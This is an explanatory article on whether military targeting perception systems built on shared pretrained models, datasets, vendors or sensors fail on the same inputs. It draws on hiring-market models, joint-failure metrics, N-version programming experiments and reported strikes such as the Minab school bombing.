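# Algorithmic monoculture in military perception: do targeting systems built on shared models, datasets and vendors fail together?

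## How targeting perception systems are built and where they can share parts

Military perception systems are programs that detect, classify or track objects in sensor data such as drone video and infrared or radar images. Armed forces use them to search more footage than analysts could watch, and some weapons steer by their output. Several forces may depend on the same program, or on programs that share a dataset or a pretrained model, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. In targeting, this raises the question of whether systems that different forces acquired separately make the same mistakes on the same inputs, and when that is worse than making different ones.

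Suppose two allied armies each field a drone with a vehicle detector, bought through separate competitions from different companies. Both drones pass over the same farm truck, a flatbed stacked with irrigation pipes, and both detectors label it a rocket launcher. An officer at a joint headquarters will reasonably count the two reports as two pieces of evidence. If both companies started from the same pretrained model and the same labelled photographs, the two reports may be worth little more than one. But a rack of pipes may also just look like a rack of launch tubes from above, in which case two detectors with nothing in common would have made the same mistake. Much of the difficulty lies in telling these explanations apart, which takes some knowledge of how developers build a detector.

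### The build, step by step

A targeting perception system depends first on its sensor. A daylight camera, a thermal camera and a synthetic aperture radar (which builds an image from radar echoes collected along the aircraft's path) record different information about the same truck. Altitude determines how many pixels the truck fills, and no later step can recover detail that the sensor did not record.

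The image then goes to the backbone, the large part of the model that turns pixels into features, which are long lists of numbers that summarise edges, textures and shapes. Objects that look alike tend to get similar lists. Drone-borne detectors usually add a neck, a component that combines features from several scales so that small vehicles are not missed (*A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring*, 2026). Labelled pictures of military equipment are scarce, so developers commonly begin with a model that someone else has already trained on other data. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues compared eight families of public detectors for military use. Seven of the eight had been pretrained on MS COCO, a collection of 328,000 photographs with labels for objects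 such as cars, apples and suitcases.

The detection head, a much smaller part on top of the backbone, converts features into a box around the object, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It might label the farm truck "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.71.

Fine-tuning adapts this general model to the military task by training it further on labelled military images, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Linear probing needs less computation because it leaves the backbone frozen and trains only a final classifier. van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tried both at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*. They took a public CLIP-type model, trained on internet images and their captions, and gave it 16 training pictures for each of 18 kinds of military vehicle. Linear probing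 raised accuracy on clear images from 55.6% without adaptation to 88.0%. For full fine-tuning, they kept the backbone frozen for the first five rounds of training, then updated it at one two-hundredth of the classifier's learning rate. This is sensible with so few pictures, but it means a nationally adapted system can keep a backbone very close to the one its developers downloaded.

The developers must then fit the model onto a chip that a drone can carry and power. They choose a smaller version of the model, store its weights with fewer digits, or remove connections that contribute little, which reduces accuracy. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that the best object detectors available for such small devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Once the drone loses its radio link, the data it holds would be the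 sole basis for a decision to strike, an analyst told Defense News (*European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting*, 2025).

In the last stage, a person or a weapon uses the output. A decision-support system gives an analyst a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and an estimate of collateral damage, and a human formally approves the strike. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) warns of automation bias at this stage, the tendency to trust a machine's output and check it less. How people use the output can matter a great deal, as in a 2019 strike in Syria that *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, software from the Pentagon's Project Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two of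 the three men inside. The survivor, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people judged it hostile.

Some weapons attack without a person approving the target. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports that in a Swedish test in January 2026, a small drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The drone acted within limits that people had set, with a pilot in reserve. Such weapons are still unusual. Steckler writes that all unmanned systems in the war in Ukraine need at least one human pilot. However, Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* reports that Ukrainian investigators believe some Russian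 drones now choose their final target themselves.

### Two kinds of error

A detector produces a false positive when it takes a non-target for a target, as with the farm truck, and a false negative when it misses a real target, such as a launcher under a tarpaulin. An army may never learn of a false negative.

The balance between missed targets and false alerts depends on a confidence threshold, the score above which the system reports a detection. In a hypothetical but plausible case, a drone surveys 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. At a low threshold the detector reports 90% of the launchers and 1% of everything else, which makes 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only one alert in twelve is right. A higher threshold might cut the false alerts to 10 and the correct ones to 6. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and which kind is more acceptable depends on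 the mission. Developers can tune the threshold with an optimisation algorithm, as *Two-Stage Swarm Intelligence Ensemble Deep Transfer Learning (SI-EDTL) for Vehicle Detection* (2025) does for a drone-borne detector, to balance precision (the share of alerts that are right) against recall (the share of real targets found).

The errors behind percentages like these are not spread evenly across images but concentrated on inputs unlike the training data. For *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. It classified 96.8% correctly on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% on new scenes, where guessing would give 2.5%. The ground around the vehicle explains a small part of the gap. A network that received only the background, with the vehicle blanked out, still scored 75.6% on familiar scenes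 but 6.9% on unfamiliar ones, because it had learned a cue that happened to go with the right answer in the training scenes. Removing that cue helped only a little. A network trained and tested on images with most of the vehicle's surroundings blanked out reached 30.8% on new scenes, against 94.7% on familiar ones.

Viewing angle had a similar effect. Average accuracy was 57% when the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees away from the nearest one in training, and 26% when the difference was 45 degrees. Shaya then withheld training images at the test angle for only a few vehicle types. At a 45-degree gap, those types scored 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when every type lacked images at that angle, and the network labelled most of their images as types it had seen at that angle. A detector trained on many launchers but no pipe-laden farm trucks would probably tend to label such a truck a launcher,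 though this is an inference from radar images of civilian vehicles to a different task.

Unfamiliar weather can also undo most of the gains from adaptation. When van Woerden and colleagues added simulated snow to their test images, from none to complete cover, adapting the model by linear probing lowered its robustness score from 54.0% to 36.0%. The score is average accuracy across all levels of snow, divided by accuracy on the clear image. Multiplying each score by the matching clear-image accuracy gives an average accuracy of about 30% before adaptation and 32% after it. Adaptation therefore raised accuracy by 32 percentage points on clear images, but by only about two on average across all levels of snow.

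Evidence from images of real military vehicles supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Liezenga and colleagues tested their public detectors on 3,316 frames filmed at a military site in France and near a test facility in Norway, which no public model could have trained on. For small objects seen from the air, none reached 10% on a strict version of average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false alarms across all thresholds. Further training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved detection from the air but worsened it from the ground. They concluded that developers still need to train on military images. The test could not measure whether detectors tell farm trucks from launchers, because it merged all vehicles into one class. The low scores also don't show whether the models failed on the same frames.

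### Where two systems can have parts in common

The two armies in the example bought their detectors from different companies, but those detectors could still share parts at five levels.

Training images and their labels are the deepest layer that targeting systems can share. A model inherits the gaps in its dataset and the judgements of the people who labelled it. If they marked ambiguous flatbeds as launchers, every model trained on those images learns to do the same. Armed forces have good reason to pool this data because it is scarce. Ukrainian authorities, for instance, can let companies train models on selections from the defence ministry's dataset, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

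Two companies with separate military images may still have downloaded the same backbone weights. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes commercial laboratories working with militaries to fine-tune foundation models, which are trained on broad data so they can be adapted to many tasks. If a shared backbone stays frozen and gives the pipes on the farm truck nearly the same features as launch tubes, no classifier on top of it can reliably tell them apart, however carefully each army labelled its own images. Fine-tuning the whole network can separate the features again, provided the training set contains examples of both.

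Sharing is stronger when both armies run the same trained detector, but even then they may not make the same mistake. If the detector gives the truck a score of 0.71, it sets off an alert in the army whose threshold is 0.6 but not in the army whose threshold is 0.8. A different camera or compression method would also change the score. A single programme can also retrain its models for each place it serves. Maven's software went to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi reports that its models first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

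A vendor's platform is the software that gathers the feeds, merges detections, ranks them and displays them. Armies with quite different detectors could use the same platform, and would then share its rules for merging reports, its default thresholds and its updates. A faulty update could reach all of them in the same week. Comparing only the detectors would not reveal such errors.

Sharing is easiest to document in the onboard hardware, but its effect on errors is least direct there. Steckler notes that investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson processors in both Russian and Ukrainian drones, and *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) reports that the Swedish test drone also ran on one. A shared chip does not by itself make systems confuse trucks with launchers, but it limits the size of the model and may steer developers towards the same few small detectors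 and the same conversion tools.

### The argument in five premises

The worry about monoculture in targeting is a chain of claims, and a person could accept some of them and reject others.

1. Sharing: separate armed forces use perception systems with common components, at one or more of the levels above.
2. Overlap: systems with common components fail on the same inputs more often than systems without them. The comparison matters, because some inputs are hard for every detector. If the farm truck would have fooled two unrelated systems, the common backbone is not to blame.
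3. Persistence: the extra overlap survives what each force does to its own system, including fine-tuning on national data and the choice of sensor and threshold.
4. Coincidence: the forces meet the inputs that trigger the common error together, in the same operation or at least before anyone has noticed and corrected it. Two detectors may share a blind spot for pipe-laden trucks and do no joint damage if only one of the armies ever flies over farmland.
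5. Harm: joint failure, with all the systems wrong on the same input, is worse than the same number of errors scattered over different inputs. In the example it is worse because the headquarters reads agreement as confirmation.

Together these points imply that armed forces whose separately acquired perception systems share components face a greater danger from targeting errors than each system's error rate suggests. The danger is also greater than it would be if the systems were equally accurate but had less in common. However, a shared component may be popular because it is good, and an army that gives it up for variety could end up with more errors in total.

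## What algorithmic monoculture means and what it does not

In farming, a monoculture is a single crop planted across a whole field, which can yield well for years until one pathogen kills all of it. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the comparison to software, because nearly all personal computers ran the same Microsoft operating system and so had the same vulnerabilities. In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (2005), an article for the magazine *;login:*, Geer described two options, which were to embrace monoculture because risk is easier to manage consistently when everything is alike, or to avoid it for the sake of survival.

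Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers "all rely on the same algorithm". They found that it can do harm even when there is no shock and the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives. The comparison with farming, by contrast, suggests that monoculture does no harm until a shock arrives, such as a disease or a computer worm.

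### A better ranking that leaves both firms worse off

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value that neither firm can see. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate than its evaluators' but the same for every customer. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest candidate on its own list who is still available.

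The Mallows model is a standard way to represent the mistakes. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a factor of φ, so a larger φ means a more accurate ranking. The result already appears with three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0, if φ is 2 for each firm's own ranking and 2.2 for the vendor's. A firm's own ranking then puts the best candidate on top 57% of the time, compared with 60% for the vendor's. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

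| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the vendor's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the vendor's ranking | 1.282 | 1.239 |

A firm gains by using the vendor's ranking, whatever the other firm does. So both use it, and both end up with 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 they would have had if the vendor did not exist.

The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. The first firm gains from the better ranking, getting 1.478 on average instead of 1.429. The second firm would get 1.054 with an independent ranking, because a fresh assessment sometimes finds a good candidate whom the first firm wrongly passed over. With the shared ranking it can only hire the runner-up, who is worth 1.000 on average, no more than a candidate picked at random. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill, which may do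 better to rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day than to hire the runner-up from its first meeting.

The loss in this example is about 0.2%, and it exists only when the vendor's φ is between roughly 2.14 and 2.22. If the vendor's ranking is less accurate than that, a firm whose rival uses it does better to keep its own. If it is more accurate, the gain on the first hire outweighs the loss on the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under the Mallows model some such range exists for any candidate values and any accuracy of the firms' own rankings. Results differ under other assumptions about errors. With normally distributed errors, they describe a three-candidate case with a loss of about 4%. In another common model, Plackett-Luce, sharing a ranking has no effect beyond its accuracy. They also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better using the same ranking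 as its competitor than an independent one of equal accuracy.

The result depends on the firms competing for the same candidates. If one person could work for both firms, each would hire the top name on its list. Both firms would then be better off sharing the vendor's ranking, which would give each of them 1.478 instead of 1.429.

This limits how far the result applies to targeting. Two armies with few missiles, choosing among the same dozen launchers, are in roughly the same position as the two firms, because a launcher that one army destroys is no longer available to the other. An independent ranking might help the second army find a launcher that the first undervalued. But the two detectors that took a farm truck for a rocket launcher were not competing, since both could report the same truck. The hiring result therefore does not support the premise that joint failure is worse than scattered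 failure in that example. Raghavan has since argued, in Hedden and Raghavan (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, even in hiring.

### When systems share only some of their parts

The two armies in the farm-truck example bought different detectors, so they do not fit Kleinberg and Raghavan's definition. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened it to cover systems that share components, such as training data or a pretrained model. It too began with hiring, where 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on a single vendor, HireVue. It focused on the applicants rather than the firms, because the same person may be rejected everywhere if every company screens with similar software. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues call this "outcome homogenization".

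Their component-sharing hypothesis connects the two ideas. It holds that if decision-makers use systems with common components, more people will fail with all of them. In targeting, the "person" is an input such as the farm truck, and the hypothesis is essentially the overlap premise. Their experiments only partly supported the hypothesis.

The hypothesis can be false only if monoculture and outcome homogenization have separate definitions. Monoculture describes how developers built the systems, and outcome homogenization describes what happens when people use them. If any two systems that fail together count as a monoculture, the hypothesis is true by definition. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish the two and point out that outcomes can be homogeneous without any algorithm. For example, hiring managers at different companies may reject the same people because they have the same prejudices.

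A definition of monoculture can also be too broad. Bommasani and colleagues list software libraries such as PyTorch and training procedures such as Adam among the things that machine-learning developers share. If those count as components, nearly every modern vision system belongs to one monoculture, leaving few systems to compare it with. So a claim about monoculture in targeting needs to name the shared component and the comparison case. For example, it could compare two detectors that have the same backbone weights with two that have different weights but similar training images.

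Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect that if current trends continue, a small number of similar models will power many AI agents, which would then share failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases. Overlapping training data could make this worse, as could training new models on the output of older ones. They base this forecast on how developers build agents, not on a count of joint failures. They also describe the underlying models as critical nodes in a network, which is a somewhat different concern. If many systems depend on one node, its failure can stop them all, whether or not they make similar mistakes when they are working.

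### Problems that resemble monoculture

Writers often treat vendor dependence and correlated errors as one concern. A blog post by prue (2025) in *AI in Government* discusses dominant vendors, reliance on Nvidia chips and correlated errors all under the heading of monoculture. An army depends on a vendor when the vendor can cut off a service or raise its price. That is a serious problem, but it is a different problem from correlated errors. The post recommends as a model a US Department of Defense policy from the 1960s to the 1980s, which required that at least two plants be able to make each critical electronic component. This protects the supply, but if both plants make the same design, their chips will have the same design flaws. Conversely, two armies can be free to leave their vendors at any time and still have detectors with the same backbone. Supply can also end for reasons unrelated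 to accuracy. Gizmodo reported that the US government had labelled the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk", although its own military was using Anthropic's model, Claude.

An outage of shared software is closer to monoculture. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. Geer's comparison with crops fits this case well. But the computers crashed whatever their users were doing, and the users knew at once. A detector that mistakes a farm truck for a launcher fails only on certain inputs, and its boxes, labels and scores look the same as when it is right. Sending an update to a few machines first will catch a crash, but it will probably miss a blind spot for irrigation pipes unless one of those machines happens to process images of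 them.

Errors can also spread from one system to another. For example, the second army's display might import a false "rocket launcher" label from the first army's detector. Both armies would then be wrong, but the second army's own detector may have had nothing to do with it. If the data link were cut, an error that had only spread would disappear from the second army's screen, while one caused by a shared backbone would remain. An error can have both causes, in which case it would also remain.

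Finally, two systems may agree because both are right. Suppose two detectors each sort 10,000 vehicles into launchers and other vehicles, and each is right 95% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they are both right about 9,025 times and both wrong about 25 times, so they agree on 9,050 vehicles. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on all 10,000 and are both wrong on 500, twenty times as many. High agreement between two good detectors is therefore poor evidence of monoculture. Bommasani and colleagues instead count joint failures and correct for how often each system fails on its own.

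### Where the definition is hard to apply

Two forces might run an identical detector in theatres that never meet, one in the Arctic and the other in a desert. This is a monoculture on either definition, but the forces never see the same vehicle, so they cannot both be wrong about the same input. The basic measure that Bommasani and colleagues propose assumes that each person deals with every decision-maker. For deployments with no people in common, such as hiring in different states, they offer a version that compares groups. One could similarly check whether both forces do badly on flatbed trucks with long loads. If they do, the shared detector is a common weakness but not yet a joint danger, because the coincidence premise fails. Sharing a detector may even be useful, since the force that discovers a mistake in the desert can warn the other before it meets such a truck.

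Detectors can fail together without monoculture. In fog, two forces' detectors may both miss a column of vehicles because neither camera can see it, even if they have no data, weights or vendor in common. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* repeats Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, that Project Maven's software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, against 84% for human analysts, but less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. If two unrelated systems both did that badly in fog, the images that at least one got right would make up less than 60% of the total, so both would be wrong on more than 40%. Changing one of the models would do little to prevent these shared failures.

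The answer depends on what counts as an alternative, however. Synthetic aperture radar works through fog, so a force that had bought radar instead of a daylight camera might have found the column. If both forces chose cameras because every vendor offers them, it seems reasonable to call the type of sensor a shared component. Fog hinders all camera-based systems, whatever their backbone, so anyone who attributes a joint failure to a shared backbone should check whether systems with a different backbone and the same kind of sensor also fail.

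Two forces that use the same out-of-date target list are harder to classify. A strike in Iran shows how such a list can lead to error. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Airwars (2026), which assesses civilian casualties, reports at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to the United States, which had not publicly accepted responsibility by mid-October.

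The error seems to have started in a US database that still listed the building as a military site, although it had been a school for years, and Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, reportedly adopted that classification (heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, citing media reports). CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of American press reports, says that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed the site had changed, with brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Three sources told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

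Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was the likelier explanation. In September, press accounts of the Pentagon's unreleased review listed over-reliance on AI and outdated intelligence among the causes. According to CCTV's summary, some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information. The summary also quotes a Palantir spokesperson, who said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the military had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

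These positions are partly compatible, because software can work as its makers intended and still contribute to a disaster if its users believe it checks something it does not. But the cause is not officially settled. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, relays an October Bloomberg report that Pentagon officials intended to hold back their findings until after the midterm elections. The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

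On these accounts, a single force acted on its own country's records, so Minab was not a joint failure of two forces. O'Connor reports that Maven helped the campaign strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Anyone who wrongly trusted Maven to flag stale records may have done so for many of those targets. That would be one decision-maker repeating a mistake, whereas monoculture requires several decision-makers.

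Suppose, though, that an allied air force had checked the same entry from the same list with another vendor's detector, built on a different backbone and trained on different images. If that detector was looking at old pictures, it could have recognised every building correctly and the allied officers would still have approved the strike. The list is not part of either perception system, and replacing one of the detectors would not have corrected it. The error therefore belongs with those that spread from one system to another, although a broad reading of Bommasani and colleagues' definition might count the list as a shared component. Sources told Semafor, for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. A second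 detector given only old photographs would have had the same problem. A recent photograph would have given even the original detector a better chance of flagging the target as doubtful.

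## How to measure whether systems fail together

Suppose detectors A and B each miss 100 of the 1,000 rocket launcher images in a test set. The number of images both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and it can't be calculated from their accuracy scores alone. Evaluators have to run both detectors on the same images and record which images each one misses.

The joint failure rate is the share of inputs on which all the systems are wrong. If the errors are independent, knowing that A missed an image does not change the chance that B missed it, so the joint failure rate is the product of the two miss rates, here 10% × 10% = 1%, or 10 launchers. H and κ both measure how far the real overlap departs from independence.

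### H and κ for two detectors

Bommasani and colleagues define the homogenization ratio as

H = joint failure rate ÷ (a × b)

where a and b are the failure rates of detectors A and B. With more systems, the divisor is the product of all their failure rates. An H of 1 means that the systems fail together as often as independence predicts, and an H of 0 means that they never all fail on the same input. Inaccurate systems often fail together by chance, so a raw joint failure rate mostly reflects how bad they are. Dividing by the expected rate makes it possible to notice accurate systems that keep failing the same few people.

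Error consistency, κ, comes from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who wanted to know whether image classifiers and humans make mistakes on the same pictures. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between two raters. Observed agreement is the share of inputs on which both systems are right or both are wrong. Chance agreement is what independent systems would reach, (1 − a)(1 − b) + ab. Then

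κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the two launcher detectors, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A κ of 0.5 means that their actual agreement is halfway between 0.82 and 1, so they agree on 91% of the 1,000 images and disagree on 90. Each detector misses 100 launchers, so the 90 disagreements must split evenly into 45 launchers that only A misses and 45 that only B misses. Both detectors therefore miss the other 55.

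| Errors of A and B | Launchers both miss | Joint failure rate | H | κ | Share of A's misses that B catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 1% | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Partly the same | 55 | 5.5% | 5.5 | 0.5 | 45% |
| Identical | 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 0% |

Neither measure can be interpreted without the systems' individual failure rates. Two detectors with identical errors have an H of 10 if they each miss 10% of targets, 100 if they miss 1%, and 2.5 if they miss 40%. An H of 2.5 can therefore mean that errors overlap completely or fairly little. H also grows with the number of systems. Three detectors with identical errors that each miss 10% of targets have an H of 100.

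κ has a ceiling too, when the detectors differ in accuracy. If A misses 10% of launchers and B misses 30%, including every launcher that A misses, κ is only 0.41. B catches none of A's errors, but the number looks moderate.

Missed targets and false alarms need separate calculations. If each detector misses 10% of launchers and raises a false alarm on 1% of other vehicles, H can reach 10 for the misses and 100 for the false alarms. Pooling all the images would mostly measure results on the other vehicles, because there are many more of them.

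κ also ignores what the wrong answers were. If A labels the farm truck a rocket launcher and B labels it an ambulance, κ treats them as agreeing, since both are wrong. A headquarters that saw both labels would notice the conflict. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a version of κ called CAPA that counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. Two models that split 49–51 and 51–49 between a pair of options give opposite answers but hardly differ, and CAPA reflects that.

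Small test sets are a further problem because joint failures are rare. Some of the tests that Geirhos and colleagues analysed had only 160 images. Two independent detectors that each miss 10% of targets would both miss 1.6 of 160 on average, but about 8% of the time they would both miss four or more, giving an apparent H of about 2.5 or higher by chance. Geirhos and colleagues simulated 100,000 experiments with independent observers to see how far κ strays from zero by chance, because the original formula for κ's confidence interval was wrong, although many publications still used it.

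### Why separate development does not make errors independent

Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone fielded a vehicle detector. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, a few fairly reliable programs make an extremely reliable system.

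Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independent teams should not be expected to produce independent failures. They considered all the versions of a program that developers might write to a given specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the proportion of those versions that fail on x, which is also the chance that a version picked at random fails on it.

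Take one input and two versions picked at random. Each fails on the input with probability θ(x). Because the teams worked separately, both fail with probability θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of this over all the inputs that the systems will meet, E[θ²]. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

joint failure rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the rate at which versions would fail together if their failures were independent. A variance is never negative, so on average separately built versions fail together at least that often. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

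Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 launchers stand in the open, where a typical detector misses 2% of them, and 100 are under tarpaulins, where it misses 82%. Each detector then misses 18 launchers in the open and 82 under tarpaulins, or 10% overall, as before. If two detectors from unrelated companies, with no data or weights in common, err independently within each group, they both miss about 67 of the covered launchers (82% × 82%) and fewer than one of those in the open. The joint failure rate is 6.8%, H is 6.8 and κ is 0.64. That is more overlap than in the middle row of the table, although these detectors share nothing. H is 1 within each group, and the excess overlap appears only when the groups are pooled.

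Adding detectors of the same kind would barely help. A majority vote among three of them would still miss about 9.3% of the launchers, compared with 2.8% if their failures were independent. With more detectors, the miss rate would rise towards 10%, because most detectors miss a covered launcher and outvote the few that see it. Eckhardt and Lee found more generally that voting cannot push the failure rate below a certain floor whenever more than half of all possible versions fail on some inputs.

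Their milder example may be closer to well-tested software. On about 99% of inputs, no version fails. At most 10% of versions fail on any one input, and the average version fails about twice in 10,000 runs. If versions failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail less than once in a billion runs. Because some inputs are harder than others, reaching that rate takes seventeen versions.

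Systems fail together less often when they find different inputs difficult. According to *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends Eckhardt and Lee's model, developing the versions by deliberately different methods lowers the chance that they fail together. Suppose that army B replaces its camera with a radar that has no trouble with tarpaulins but misses 82% of a different 100 launchers, those parked against buildings, and 2% of the rest. Each army still misses 10% of the launchers, but both now miss the same launcher only 0.4% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Changing the sensor may therefore reduce shared failures more than changing the vendor.

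Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the versions were separate draws from the population, so on any given input one version's failure has no bearing on another's. A shared component breaks that assumption. If A and B have the same backbone, they may both miss the same particular launcher out of several that are equally difficult for detectors in general. One can write this as an extra term:

joint failure rate = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) + S

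where S is the additional joint failure that comes from sharing. The overlap premise is a claim about S. H and κ, calculated in the usual way, measure Var(θ) and S together.

### Twenty-seven programs for launching an interceptor

The best-known test of independence used a simple anti-missile program. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a version from the same specification, without discussing the work. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the acceptance test would not remove the same mistake from every version.

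Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. The chance of such an excess if failures were independent is negligible (z = 100.51, where a value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level).

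In one extreme case, version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to share about 0.3 of a failure. H for the pair is about 1,070 and κ is 0.51. Anyone who used version 20 to check version 8 would have caught none of its errors. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or classmate does not explain the result.

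The students made some of the same mistakes for understandable reasons. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to treat one point as the corner of an angle and check whether the angle is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Because the rest of their code differed, this mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, but the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and testing may catch the one-off mistakes, so that common mistakes make up a larger share of those that remain.

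Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several former students rejected the experiment. They argued that it had used a casual classroom process, a small problem and too little testing, and that proper N-version development would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, developers found 82 faults before acceptance, only one pair of which was identical. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the UCLA group had counted identical faults and never tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had built 20 programs, tested them for independence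 and also rejected it.

Some evidence favours the critics on a narrower point. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that in a set of 20 programs, fewer than 12% of 61 distinct faults showed any positive correlation. Most of the shared faults were trivial and easy to catch with proper testing. But a count of faults does not show how often programs fail together, because one common fault can cause many joint failures. The finding that separately written programs do not fail independently has held up. Knight and Leveson noted that nobody had run a controlled comparison, so it was still unclear how much the overlap would shrink under more disciplined development.

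Redundancy greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, even though the programs' errors were correlated. Individual programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and groups of three failed on 0.004%.

Two recent studies replaced the students with AI systems. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents and tested the 48 programs that passed the acceptance screen, again on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Taking the majority output of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. Ron and colleagues traced many of the common failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson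 had thought that ambiguity played no part in the common failures they found.

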